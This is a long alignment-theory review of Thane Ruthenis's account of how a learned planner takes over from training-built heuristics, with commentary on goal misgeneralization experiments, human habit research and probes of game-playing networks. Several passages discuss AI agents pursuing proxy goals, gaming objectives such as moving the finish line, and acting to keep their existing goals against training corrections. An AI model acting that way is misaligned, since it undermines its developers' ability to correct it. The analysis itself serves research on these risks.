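This only shows that training would not replace the heuristics all at once. Training could leave them in charge of most levels and have the planner pursue the outer objective in the rest. Ruthenis answers that building a goal around a complicated objective takes many updates, and that the planner would contribute nothing in the meantime, so no gradient would lead to such a goal. That holds only if a half-built goal is useless, and a planner with a crude goal like "get to the door" might well earn some points at once.

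Connecting the planner to the heuristics should help immediately. Ruthenis expects the heuristics to share a world model by this time, along with a channel in which each registers how strongly it is active, because the agent needs some way to settle conflicts between them. These strengths need not be on the same scale, so a heuristic that ranges from 0 to 10 will always lose to one that ranges from 30 to 500. The world model and the channel both have a regular format, so training could connect the planner to them with few changes. The heuristics could then use the planner to improve at what they already do.

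A commenter thought no separate step was needed, because planners probably develop out of heuristics that control parts of the planning machinery. Ruthenis agreed that this was likely but wanted an account that held wherever the planner came from. If the commenter is right, the heuristics control the planner from the start, and the argument about lost know-how is needed only to explain why training would not disconnect them from it later.

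### Three kinds of interference

Ruthenis describes three ways heuristics can steer a planner, all of which he thinks we can observe in ourselves. They can set the problem it works on, as when someone in pain can think only about how to stop the pain. They can bias its search, as when fear keeps someone from considering any plan that involves the thing they fear. They can also override its output, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat regardless of what they had planned.

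A planner would probably detect a heuristic most easily when it overrides the plan. If the agent planned to stand still and then jumped, the mismatch shows that something other than the plan caused the jump. A heuristic that biases the search for plans leaves less evidence, because the agent never considers the plans it excludes and so can't compare them with what it did. A heuristic that sets the problem may be the hardest to notice, because the planner can solve the problem perfectly without checking whether it was worth solving.

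### Working out what a heuristic is for

The planner would do better if it could predict the heuristics and use their know-how. Training could achieve this by making each heuristic easier to read, one at a time, or by making the planner better at interpreting them. Ruthenis thinks the second route is plausibly faster, since one improvement would help with every heuristic.

The planner could start by recording when each heuristic becomes active and what happens next, but it might wait a long time for an informative situation. It can speed this up by imagining situations. For example, it might imagine a missile flying at the player and notice a pull to jump, then check whether the pull remains when the missile is flying overhead or a wall is in its path. It can also simulate what would happen if the player jumped. If the pull appears only when the missile is on course to hit, and jumping always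 leaves the player unhurt, the heuristic is probably for avoiding damage.

In one of Ruthenis's examples, a traveller sleeping in an unfamiliar forest hears crunching noises and is suddenly alert without knowing why. If an animal then attacks, the traveller can turn the reaction into an explicit rule about noises at night. The traveller can use this rule to plan ahead, by camping away from waterfalls that would drown out the noises, and to warn a child who has never had the reaction. If the traveller also works out that the rule is for avoiding ambushes, the planner can act as a heuristic generator and derive further rules, such as watching for strange smells or for grass that moves silently.

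The commenter suggested a simpler route to self-knowledge. If training rewards an agent for predicting what it will observe, it will also learn to predict its own reactions, such as stopping to stare at the doughnuts when it had planned to leave the shop. Ruthenis replied that this is still one part of the agent modelling the heuristics from the outside. Prediction also falls short of what his account requires, because an agent could predict every one of its jumps without knowing what jumping is for.

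### From a rule against killing to a concern for lives

The planner next combines the heuristics' purposes. Suppose one heuristic keeps some quantity *x* near a target and another does the same for *y*. The planner looks for a third quantity, *z*, that depends on both and stays steady as long as they do. If it finds one, it concludes that *z* was the purpose of both heuristics and adopts *z* as a goal, about as strong as the two old goals combined. It then treats *x* and *y* only as ways of controlling *z*.

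Ruthenis applies this to a woman with an instinctive aversion to killing. We can add a second heuristic that makes her pull people out of danger. The first keeps the number of people she kills at zero, and the second reduces the number who drown or fall. Both affect how many people die, so she concludes that she dislikes people dying and starts to minimise deaths directly. Her behaviour hardly changes in ordinary life. But if she could save five people by killing a serial killer, the old rule would forbid it, while the new goal would favour it because fewer people would die.

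A lighter example is a man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. He decides that what he really valued was status, and would then happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

When two purposes have nothing in common, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion on the Oxford comma, the planner keeps both. When they conflict, it trades one off against the other according to their activation strengths. It can also break a combined goal into its parts and try again. For example, someone whose concern for health always outweighs the desire to smoke might realise that smoking was a way to relax and feel cool, and find a harmless way to do both. Repeating these steps leaves the planner with far fewer goals, possibly just one.

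Ruthenis's procedure includes no test for whether a reaction is evidence of what a heuristic is for or a mistake. In the killing example, the woman's aversion could be for reducing deaths, but it could equally be for not becoming a killer or for avoiding revenge. These all lead to the same behaviour in everyday life, so the planner has to imagine a case where they differ, such as the serial killer. If she still recoils, then by the method that worked for the jump rule, her reaction is evidence that the aversion was never about the number of deaths. To reach Ruthenis's conclusion, the planner has to treat that reaction as a mistake instead.

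One theory of moral judgement would explain why the aversion to killing might be a mistake. According to *Models of morality*, one of the brain's decision systems values actions by how they turned out in the past. Pushing a door has usually gone well and pushing a person has usually gone badly, so the system assigns a high value to pushing doors and a low value to pushing people, even when the results would be reversed. If the aversion to killing works like this, thinking about outcomes would correct a flaw. But it would not settle which outcomes matter, because past violence also led to guilt, punishment and lost friendships.

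Ruthenis was also unsure which heuristics should count as evidence of an agent's values. A habit of folding blankets in a certain way seems like a skill rather than a clue to what someone values, but an agent with many heuristics for winning at chess might reasonably conclude that it values winning. He eventually decided that every heuristic counts, but that one like blanket-folding is too weak to have much effect.

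### Why the order matters

The result also depends on which purposes the planner combines first. Ruthenis imagines someone with three equally strong reactions to spiders: enjoying looking at them, enjoying reading about their biology, and wanting to flee when one is near. In a country with few spiders, this person spends years looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, and combines the first two reactions into "I like spiders". After moving to a country full of spiders, they discover their fear. They might settle on liking spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear altogether. If all three reactions had been active from the start, the person might have decided that spiders are quite interesting but too frightening.

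Suppose a person likes looking at spiders, likes reading about their biology, and feels an urge to flee from them, each with a strength of 1. When a spider walks across the table, the pleasure of looking at it and the urge to flee tie, because the interest in reading isn't active. But if the two positive reactions have already merged into a general liking for spiders with a strength of 2, the full liking is active and outweighs the fear by 2 to 1. Merging them lets the interest in biology influence situations where it previously had no effect.

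An agent can undo some of this by returning to its original reactions and recombining them. Ruthenis thinks this is harder for people, whose brains keep learning. Someone who lives by a combined goal for long enough develops new habits around it, and the original reactions may fade without reinforcement. In a network with frozen weights, the original heuristics stay the same, so the agent can always start again. He suggests that the order might therefore matter much less for such a network, although early mistakes could still affect what it does in the meantime.

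### Heuristics that block their own revision

Some heuristics may interfere with revision itself. Ruthenis's examples include a spiritual person who refuses to consider a world without spirits, and someone who rejects any reasoning that ends in hating their friends. He suspects that people who live by strict moral rules have stopped combining their values at some point and accepted that their decisions won't be entirely consistent.

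A weak heuristic that can veto its own reinterpretation will survive unchanged, while a much stronger one without a veto may end up as a minor part of some broader goal. Ruthenis leaves open what would cause vetoes to develop.

A heuristic could also block revision by accident. Suppose the agent avoids imagining the player being hit. The planner then can't run the imagined tests that would show what the jump rule is for or when it is unnecessary. This protects the rule from revision, even though training never favoured the avoidance for that reason.

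The planner can also go wrong without any interference. It may misjudge what a heuristic is for. It may also adopt a religion or philosophy that offers ready-made answers, and its final goals might then have little to do with the heuristics it started with.

### Do the heuristics have to lose control?

Ruthenis expects the planner to take over gradually as it understands more of the heuristics. The commenter saw no reason for this, since broad heuristics could direct reflection and use the planner as a tool. In that case, nothing would lead a heuristic that protects people to support plans in which people die, however clever the reasoning. The commenter also expected many human concerns, such as going home or making people happy, to carry over to new environments without being merged into anything more abstract.

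Ruthenis replied that the heuristics would merge because training would build that tendency into the agent, not because they would choose to. Suppose we rewarded someone for making people happy, but only within one society. They would learn only that society's customs. If we kept moving them to new societies, the old customs would keep failing, and they would do better by asking what customs are for. Training would then favour treating heuristics as hints about a purpose, and a planner that knows the purpose can overrule the hints. For example, a traveller who is almost certain that a forest contains no predators can ignore their alarm at a crunching noise.

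The forest example does not fully support Ruthenis's argument. The traveller can ignore the alarm because its purpose, avoiding predators, is already achieved. A heuristic that protects people may have no further purpose, and then the planner has no grounds for overruling it. The example of the many societies is better, but it shows that training would favour asking what customs are for, not that it would favour merging everything the agent cares about. The commenter also generally distrusted arguments about what training would select for. Ruthenis said he had tried to consider only small changes that would improve performance at the time.

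Another commenter argued that the planner already serves many separate goals by the time merging begins. While working on one of them, it might predict that the agent will soon merge that goal away, and try to prevent this. Ruthenis answered that a planner working out how to escape immediate danger has no reason to think about the agent's future values, and that merging might become established before the agent is clever enough to resist it. But he conceded that some people do resist, distrusting abstract arguments about the greater good and keeping their old rules, so the process can stop at any point. With that concession, his model no longer predicts that the planner always wins, because the outcome depends on how strong the tendency to merge is compared with the heuristics.

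### Habit and planning in people

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied a similar relationship in people for decades, usually calling it habit and planning. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he realises his mistake, he goes to another door. His planner corrects the action, but we can't tell whether it has changed the habit until we see which door he heads for the next day.

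Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an influential account of whether the planner or the habit controls behaviour. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* summarises accounts of this kind as giving control to whichever system is less uncertain about the value of the available actions. The planner is generally less uncertain early on and the habit later, so practice shifts control from planning to habit, the opposite of the takeover Ruthenis expects. The two views are compatible if the environment keeps changing, but only if the changes make the habit's estimates less certain. The value estimate for a jump rule that has succeeded thousands of times may remain very certain even in a level where jumping breaks vases.

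Planning and habit can share control of an action. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes an agent that takes a weighted average of the values the two systems assign, and applies the idea to smokers who have decided to quit. Suppose planning values a cigarette at −4 and habit values it at +6. Away from cigarettes, the habit is inactive and the smoker sincerely intends to abstain. The sight of a packet activates the habit. If the two systems have equal weight, the average is +1, and the smoker lights up even though planning still values the cigarette at −4.

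The two-step task is the standard experiment for separating habit from planning, and Wang and colleagues gave a version of it to their trained networks. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the usual design. A person chooses between two options, each of which leads to one of two second stages 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent. They then choose again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent. Wins after the less likely second stage again help distinguish habit from planning, because habit favours repeating the first choice while planning favours switching.

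Simulations in the same paper showed that planning doesn't earn more on this task. A simplified calculation shows why the advantage is small. If the best choice pays out 75 per cent of the time at one stage and 25 per cent at the other, aiming for the better stage wins 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the worse one. With payouts of 55 and 45 per cent, the figures are 52 and 48 per cent. Someone who relies on habit in this task may therefore be able to plan but have little reason to do so.

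A habit can also look like planning in this task, since people, like Wang and colleagues' network, could be following a fixed rule about what to choose after each kind of win. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally swapped which stage each option usually led to, so that such a rule would stop working.

Similarly, behavior that looks habitual may come from the planner. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* argues that the two systems form a hierarchy instead of competing as equals. On this kind of account, the planner can choose a whole sequence of actions as a unit, which then runs without further planning and looks like a habit. The planner would then be selecting a heuristic. The two experiments in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* separated the two explanations and found evidence for both. People repeated actions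 that had been rewarded, and they also planned with ready-made sequences.

### Habits that supply goals and options

Habits can also influence people before they start to plan. Cushman and Morris, in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), reported evidence that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Habit requires less computation than planning, so this would save effort while keeping the flexibility of planning where it is most useful. Selecting goals by habit is an example of the first of Ruthenis's three kinds of interference, in which a heuristic determines which problem the planner works on.

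A habit of choosing a goal has different effects from a habit of pressing a button. In one example, buttons 1 and 2 usually lead to room A, and buttons 3 and 4 usually lead to room B. Someone presses button 1 to get to room A, lands in room B by chance, and wins. Next time, only buttons 2 and 3 are available. Planning favours button 3, because the person just won in room B. A habit of pressing button 1 favours neither button, but a habit of aiming for room A favours button 2, even though the person didn't press it last time.

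Habit may also affect which options people think of. *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016) reports eight experiments, some of them about choosing food. An option's general value mainly determined whether it came to mind, while its value in the particular situation guided the final choice. Options that were usually good kept coming to mind even when the task ruled them out. This interference is mild because people can still reject a bad option, though they can't choose a good option that never occurs to them.

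That may help to explain why people persist with a familiar method when a better one exists, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. A typical puzzle asks someone to measure out an amount of water using three jars. Suppose that several puzzles in a row require filling the largest jar, then pouring off enough to fill the middle one once and the smallest one twice. The next puzzle has jars of 10, 32 and 4 litres and a target of 14. The familiar method works, since 32 − 10 − 4 − 4 = 14, but so does adding 10 and 4. Someone who uses the old method gets the right answer, so nothing prompts them to look for the shorter one. Likewise, nothing would prompt an agent to look for a better jump rule if its current one were adequate but not ideal.

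People can persist with goals as well as methods. *Building momentum* compares several models of how people value long-term goals, all with the same rule for the probability of keeping the current one:

$$p_{\text{stay}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+c_G+\beta A)}}$$

Here *A* is the value of the current goal minus the value of the best alternative, *β* is the person's sensitivity to that difference, *c* is the cost of switching, and *c*<sub>G</sub> is a tendency to repeat earlier choices. If *c* and *c*<sub>G</sub> add up to 2 and *βA* is −1, the person will keep the worse goal 73 per cent of the time. Since every model includes this rule, comparing the models doesn't test it. Some of the persistence may also be sensible, because switching goals often has a real cost.

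### Losses that cut planning short

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence that a reaction can bias the search itself. In the study, 46 people learned to move between six states by pressing one of two buttons. Each move won or lost them a fixed amount, and they tried to earn as much as possible over two to eight moves. With eight moves there are 256 sequences, too many to check them all. The largest gain was always 140, but the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group.

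The researchers suspected that people stop thinking about a sequence once they come to a large loss. When the loss was 140, stopping did no harm, because an equally good sequence always avoided it. When the loss was 70, stopping often meant missing a much better sequence. For example, one route from the third state combined the large loss, the large gain and a loss of 20. It totaled −20 in the group with the 140 loss, the same as the best alternative, but +50 in the group with the 70 loss.

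Huys and colleagues modelled the value of each action as

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *R* is the immediate gain or loss from action *a* in state *s*, *s′* is the next state, and *γ* is the probability of stopping the search at that point. They gave *γ* one value after large losses and another after all other moves. Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a gain of 140. The two moves together are worth +70, but someone with a 60 per cent chance of stopping after the loss would value them at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and avoid them.

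A model in which people searched every sequence to the end matched 77 per cent of their choices. The best model, which included stopping after losses, matched 91 per cent. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after large losses than after other moves. It did not differ detectably between the groups, although stopping worsened results much more in some groups than in others. People could still accept a large loss to reach a later gain when only a few moves remained, but they tended to miss that gain when the same choice came up deeper in a longer sequence.

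Loss aversion doesn't explain this. People treated a loss as about 1.4 times as important as an equal gain, so a loss of 70 would count as 98, and a gain of 140 would still outweigh it. The evidence for stopping also remained after the analysis accounted for loss aversion.

A second reaction looked even more like the jump rule. From the sixth state, one move lost 20 but made the gain of 140 reachable, and people with at least two moves left chose that move 90 per cent of the time. With one move left, they could no longer reach the gain and the other button would have won 20, but they still chose the loss about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers explained this by adding a learned attraction to states that had usually led to rewards.

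These results show that reactions can distort planning even in people who understand the task, but not where the reactions come from. Huys and colleagues call the stopping "Pavlovian", meaning a reflexive response to something bad. If it is partly inborn, it is less like a heuristic built by training.

In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 30 unmedicated people with depression and 31 healthy people. Both groups tended to stop at large losses, which replicated the main effect. A secondary finding from 2012, that people with more symptoms of mild depression were more likely to stop after large losses, did not replicate. The researchers found no relationship between stopping and symptoms and no difference between the groups, although they had predicted that depressed people would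 stop less.

The best model now gave each size of gain and loss its own weight, which had not improved the best model in 2012. It left out the learned attraction, which no longer explained enough to justify the extra complexity, so the second reaction is less secure than the first. The new study confirms that people cut their planning short at large losses. But it used a largest loss of 140 for everyone, the version in which stopping had not worsened results before, so the evidence that people keep cutting their planning short when this worsens their results still comes from the two groups in the original experiment that faced smaller losses.

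## What goal the mechanism would serve

A heuristic generator needs some standard for deciding which heuristics to produce. Thane Ruthenis argues in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that training would supply it. As an agent improves, greedy training corrects it less, so training moves towards an agent that needs no correction. He originally claimed that, in diverse environments, this agent would explicitly represent the outer objective and pursue nothing else.

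His critic replied that this confuses how an agent organises its decisions with what it aims at. Even a wrapper-mind could have a fixed goal that was merely correlated with the score. Suppose one boat-racing agent cares about winning and another cares about applause, and the crowd always applauds the winner. Both race equally well, so training would not favour either.

Ruthenis answered that more variety, such as races without a crowd, would separate them. The critic thought the extra races might only teach the applause-seeker that silent races also score points, without making it care about them. An agent can also avoid correction without pursuing the objective, for instance if it stops trying anything new.

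Ruthenis later clarified that he expected agents to pursue the natural goal that the rewards suggest, such as winning the race, rather than the reward signal itself. The critic doubted that rewards alone determine such a goal. Teaching a dog to sit with treats works largely because the dog likes treats and already tries out different postures. What the dog learns depends on the dog as well as on the rule for giving treats.

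### Why a capable generator might aim at the score

Ruthenis's better argument is about how a heuristic generator becomes capable. A crude generator needs many small improvements, and training has to strengthen each one. Training does this if the agent uses the generator to win races, because each improvement then helps it win more of them. If the agent uses the generator for something else, improvements don't raise the agent's score, so the generator stays crude. Ruthenis concludes that any training process that produces a powerful generator will also have aimed it at something close to the outer objective.

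The critic objected that this shows only that the right aim helps. Suppose a powerful generator takes 1,000 units of reinforcement to build (the numbers here are invented). A generator aimed at winning might collect 1,200 units during training, and one aimed at a proxy might collect 1,050. Both would become powerful, even though the first collects more. Ruthenis would have to show that a generator with another aim collects less than the 1,000 it needs.

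He also expected scarcity to remove other goals. Some races might leave the boat just enough fuel to finish, so an agent that used any for another goal would lose. Training would then weaken that goal in proportion to the points the agent lost by pursuing it. This would teach the agent to save fuel when fuel is short, but the agent could keep its other goal and learn to pursue it only when it has fuel to spare.

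### What training never gets to reinforce

The critic's main reply was close to Alex Turner's point about the unvisited blueberry, that training can only reinforce what the agent does. In CoastRunners, the boat can score by hitting targets in a lagoon. If it happens to circle there early on and scores, training strengthens the circling. The boat then rarely reaches the finish line, so training has few chances to strengthen finishing.

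The critic's more extreme example uses MuZero, a program that learns to play board games and plans with a learned model. Suppose developers take a version that plays chess well and reward it only for marching its king into the open. It has learned to protect its king, and its search considers moves its policy rates highly, so it may never reach the rewarded position. The new reward would then have no effect, however large it was.

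Ruthenis conceded that he was used to thinking about training on fixed data and had neglected exploration. He still expected any process that produced general intelligence to require a curious agent, since an incurious one would never discover strategies as odd as inventing technology. He also noted that the MuZero example partly counts against the critic, because if the program never earns the only available reward, training never strengthens anything and the program doesn't get better at chess either. Poor exploration can preserve an unintended goal, but it doesn't explain how the agent would get better at pursuing it.

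### Winning races and turning doughnuts

To argue this point further, Ruthenis imagined a version of the boat race that rewards only winning. The agent has somehow come to like doing doughnuts, which are tight circles in the water, and prefers artful ones. It does a few doughnuts and then races to the finish.

Suppose its skills at cornering and at doughnuts both start at 10 points, and practice during a race adds 5 points to each. When the race ends, the agent's memory resets and both gains disappear. However, the agent wins faster when it corners well, so training strengthens whatever made it corner well, and it starts the next race at 10.1. Artful and clumsy doughnuts lead to the same reward, so doughnut skill starts at 10 again. If this continues for 500 races, the agent's skills at the end of a race are

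$$Q_{\text{corner}}=10+0.1\times 500+5=65,\qquad Q_{\text{doughnut}}=10+5=15$$

Cornering improves both within and across races, while doughnuts improve only within one.

Ruthenis expects the gap to widen further because training can also improve the agent's ability to learn during a race. An agent that learns cornering unusually quickly gets a better result, so training strengthens whatever made it learn quickly. An agent gets no such advantage from quickly improving at doughnuts.

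The critic's claim that skill transfers between goals matters most here. If the agent learns cornering and doughnuts with the same machinery, training on cornering also improves its ability to learn doughnuts. Suppose 500 races raise the gain from practice from 5 points to 30. The agent's doughnut skill then rises from 10 to 40 during each race, even though training never rewarded doughnuts. If the machinery works only for cornering, doughnut skill still reaches only 15.

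Doughnuts also take time. Ruthenis argues that training would favour shorter ones, since they go with faster wins, until the agent stopped making them. The critic agreed in theory but replied that real training never runs to that limit. A habit that adds a tenth of a second to each race might easily outlast training, though one that adds ten seconds probably would not. The critic also suggested that practice could have a lasting effect. If training gives more credit to actions closer to the reward, it will most strengthen the last doughnuts before the finish, which after some practice are also the most artful. This could work, depending on how the training algorithm assigns credit.

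### How early can an agent practise for its own ends?

Ruthenis says his view depends on how soon agents learn to improve within an episode at things training does not reward. If they learn this quickly, he sees no strong pressure to point the generator in any one direction, and he would probably move towards shard theory. If they learn it only late, for most of training the generator can improve only by raising the score.

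He expects an agent to practise for its own ends only late, because he thinks it would first need a sophisticated generator, and only rewarded practice could have made the generator sophisticated. The boat that likes doughnuts may try to make each one artful, but to make the second better than the first, it has to compare them and work out what to change. That takes machinery for improving itself, and he doesn't see why training would build it for doughnuts.

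The critic thought this kind of learning was much more basic. When a hungry baby reaches for a bottle and misses to one side, the baby adjusts, and the next reach is closer. Older children do the same with more abstract intentions. Ruthenis replied that a baby's brain changes its connections as it goes, whereas the boat's weights change only after the race.

That difference depends on the training algorithm. The critic pointed to *temporal-difference learning*, in which the agent also learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from its current state. Leaving out discounting of later rewards, the size of the update after each step depends on

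$$\delta=r+V(s')-V(s)$$

where *r* is the reward received on that step, and *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s′*) are the estimates before and after it. If a clean turn raises the estimate from 40 points to 45, then *δ* is 5, and training strengthens the turn before any reward arrives. A learned part of the agent therefore helps to determine what training strengthens. The critic doubted that methods without something like this could produce general intelligence at all, because the agent would learn only on the rare occasions when it stumbled on complete success. Ruthenis said he wasn't familiar with this factor and would have to study it.

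Temporal-difference learning weakens his claim that only the outer reward strengthens anything, but the agent still depends on that reward. If the value function overrates doughnuts, *δ* will be negative when the expected points fail to arrive, and the estimate will fall. The agent can use a mistaken prediction to reinforce doughnuts only as long as it avoids finding out that the prediction is wrong.

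Ruthenis asked for examples of agents that learn within an episode without special training for it. The networks that Duan and Wang and their colleagues trained learned within an episode even though they were small and had nothing like general intelligence, which suggests that this ability can come much earlier than Ruthenis feared. But their training rewarded them for learning quickly, and they learned how to earn more reward. Nobody tested whether they could practise something else.

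Networks like these would be fairly simple to test, because they received the reward as an input. An experimenter could freeze the weights and feed in a score for doughnuts instead of the usual reward. If the agent's doughnut score then improved, its learning machinery would work for any number supplied through that input. This would support the critic's claim about transfer but would not show that the agent could set itself such a task.

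The critic also questioned whether the crux was decisive, because an agent may not have any goals that hold across situations until its generator is already quite good. By then, the pursuit of a higher score will already have driven the generator's development, and the agent can use the generator for whatever goals it acquires. Ruthenis asked what an agent without such goals would use a generator for. The critic suggested that in an unfamiliar level, the agent might start by finding out what the controls do.

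### A general tool and the habits that direct it

Even an agent that cares only about winning has to solve many smaller problems. If it needs to build a fast boat to win, thinking about the race while choosing the shape of the hull is a distraction. The critic therefore expected the generator to accept any subgoal, and some other part of the agent to decide which subgoals to give it. An agent trained in thousands of different races would need heuristics for such different purposes that a generator specialised in "winning" would be hard to build and of little use.

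Ruthenis agreed that the generator could serve any goal, but argued that training would lead the agent to use it only to win. Training strengthens both the generator and the habit of requesting heuristics for winning when those requests lead to wins, but it strengthens neither when the agent requests heuristics for doughnuts. The agent could still ask for a fast boat if it had worked out that one would help it win.

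The generator may not have a goal of its own, in which case its purpose depends on the habits that direct it. Training shapes those habits, but only for the situations it covers.

They still disagreed about what the habits would look like inside the agent. Ruthenis imagined an agent that can win games it has never seen. A list of memorised goals would not cover new games, so the agent must have some way of choosing a suitable goal in each one. He inferred that it contains a representation of something close to winning. The critic replied that the agent may just recognise features that led to success in similar games, without working from any single goal. Ruthenis saw no practical difference between the two descriptions.

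The two goals could lead to different behaviour in unusual games. Suppose the player with the most points wins every training game, and the agent then has to play golf, where the lowest score wins. An agent that represents winning might read the rules and try for a low score. One that recognises counters and tries to raise them would play terribly, even if it found clever ways to raise its score. Both would have done equally well in training. Another commenter made a similar point with a network that moves right whenever it detects something round. Training may have produced this rule because it scored well, but the rule is about round things, and it seems misleading to describe it as an imperfect attempt to pursue the score.

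Humans are the main precedent, and both sides cited them. Ruthenis noted that humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, so natural selection had a long time to adjust their planning. The critic answered that human planning still doesn't aim at leaving as many descendants as possible. People use the same abilities to hunt, pass exams and do their jobs. Selection produced a general ability to plan and, at most, pushed people towards things that used to go with reproductive success, such as food. This is good evidence that a powerful planner need not pursue the objective it was optimized for. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because natural selection changes genes and can adjust a person's goals only indirectly, while gradient descent changes the weights that make up the agent.

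By the end, Ruthenis was claiming that if rewards at the end of an episode are the only source of learning, either the agent's goals will come to track the intended goal more closely or the agent will stop getting more capable. This is a much weaker claim than saying the agent will represent the outer objective and pursue nothing else. The critic was still somewhat sceptical but no longer disagreed very much.

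### Skill may improve faster than the goal

Ruthenis has also argued that training could improve an agent's skill faster than it corrects the agent's goal. Suppose training has connected a planner to older heuristics, which have become its goals. Training can then raise the score by improving the planner or by adjusting the goals. The goals are spread over many weights, so each update changes them only slightly. They are also already a good proxy for the outer objective, since the agent was scoring well before the planner developed. A slightly better planner, however, might improve the agent's results in almost every situation.

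We can illustrate this with a simple product:

$$\text{score}=s\times c$$

Here *s* is the share of levels in which the agent achieves its own goal, and *c* is the share of those successes that also satisfy the outer objective. If *s* is 50 per cent and *c* is 99 per cent, the agent scores 49.5 per cent. Completely correcting its goal would raise this to 50 per cent, while perfecting its skill would raise it to 99 per cent. Most of the available improvement therefore comes from skill. The two corrections become equally valuable only when *s* also reaches 99 per cent.

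The proxy may get worse as the planner improves. A weak planner that aims to cross the finish line first has to race well, but a strong one might find a way to move the line. If *c* then fell to 80 per cent, correcting the goal could gain up to 20 points, and training would start to correct it. Ruthenis expects training to alternate between improving the planner until the proxy fails and adjusting the goals until they work again. He adds that an agent that understood its situation well enough might act to keep its existing goals, which could stop the corrections.

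His two arguments are therefore compatible. More training brings the goal closer to the outer objective, but usually only after a more capable planner has exposed the difference between them. If developers stop training while the proxy still works, the agent keeps the proxy and all the skill it has gained.

The weakest assumption is that goals are hard to change. If the agent's planner takes its goal from one compact representation, a few updates might be enough to change that goal. Ruthenis again answers that the agent would lose its know-how. Evolution could replace a geneticist's values with a desire to spread her genes, and she would know exactly what a gene is but still need years to become good at spreading hers. This is plausible for large changes but less convincing for small ones, such as changing "finish first" to "finish first without moving the line", which would leave nearly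 all the old skill intact.

### Agents that keep the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end, often going straight past the coin.

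The agents had kept a proxy, and training didn't correct it because moving right and reaching the coin led to the same score. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made agents miss it less often. This supports Ruthenis's view that variety in training brings an agent's goal closer to the intended one. But the CoinRun agents may have had no generator. A set of fixed rules for running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behavior, so the experiment can't show what goal a generator would serve.

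In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests brought a reward. During training, keys were scarce and chests plentiful, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for. The proxy here was a step towards the intended goal, and the agent came to pursue it even when it didn't serve that goal. This is a problem for the idea that an agent would request subgoals only because they help it win. However, a simple attraction to keys would explain the result as well as a planner with the wrong goal would.

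*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case closer to adaptation at run time. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which varied, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, and lost points.

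This agent could pick up a new order within an episode, so it had learned a flexible way of behaving that worked in many environments. But it adapted by following its partner, and it kept following even when that was harmful. The result shows that an ability to adapt can depend on a proxy, as the critic would expect, but not that the agent could revise its own rules. An agent that revised its rules well would presumably have noticed that following lowered its score and stopped. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of the absence of a meta-level mechanism than of the goal one would serve.

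Variety may not be enough if the informative cases are rare. Suppose an agent's proxy fails in one level out of 1,000, and the agent loses a full point there. Its average score falls by only 0.001, which training may never correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can come close to the best possible average score and still pursue the wrong goal. The same is not true if training minimises the agent's largest expected regret on any level, because the rare level then counts in full.

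They also compared training methods in small grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels tended to keep the proxy. Methods that selected levels where the agent had high regret were more robust, although they did not always find the ideal policy. So the goal an agent learns depends on how often training exposes the proxy's failures and how varied the levels are. If a generator's goal develops in the same way, Ruthenis's argument will hold best when developers actively look for those failures. But the researchers trained agents to reach goals in mazes and did not check whether the agents produced any heuristics of their own.

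## Evidence from networks trained to play games

The CoinRun agents' behaviour could not show whether they contained a planner. Researchers have looked for planners inside several other game-playing networks. Nobody built a planner into these networks, so any planning inside them must have come from training.

### Probes and interventions

While a network plays, each of its units has a level of activity, which is just a number. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some feature of the situation from these numbers. The usual kind is linear and gives each possible answer *k* a score,

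$$\ell_k=w_k\cdot g$$

where *g* is the list of activity levels and *w*ₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

For example, researchers could record an agent's internal activations in levels where jumping fires a shot and levels where it doesn't, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe worked on new levels, the activations would contain that information, but the agent might not use it. The probe might also be computing the answer from details of the screen, so researchers often train a second probe on the raw input for comparison.

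In an *intervention*, researchers change the agent's activity and check whether its behaviour changes too. The simplest one adds *w*ₖ to *g*, which raises the score for answer *k* by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose researchers did this in a normal level, so that the agent's activity indicated that jumping shoots. If the agent then stopped jumping near vases, that would mean it uses this information when it decides whether to jump.

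Even then, the researchers would have changed the jump rule's influence themselves. A meta-level mechanism has to do this without their help.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Most of the work on planning uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

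In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 four-box levels. The network had three layers that ran three times before each move, with no built-in world model or search procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels. An older design with built-in simulations of the future solved 84 per cent.

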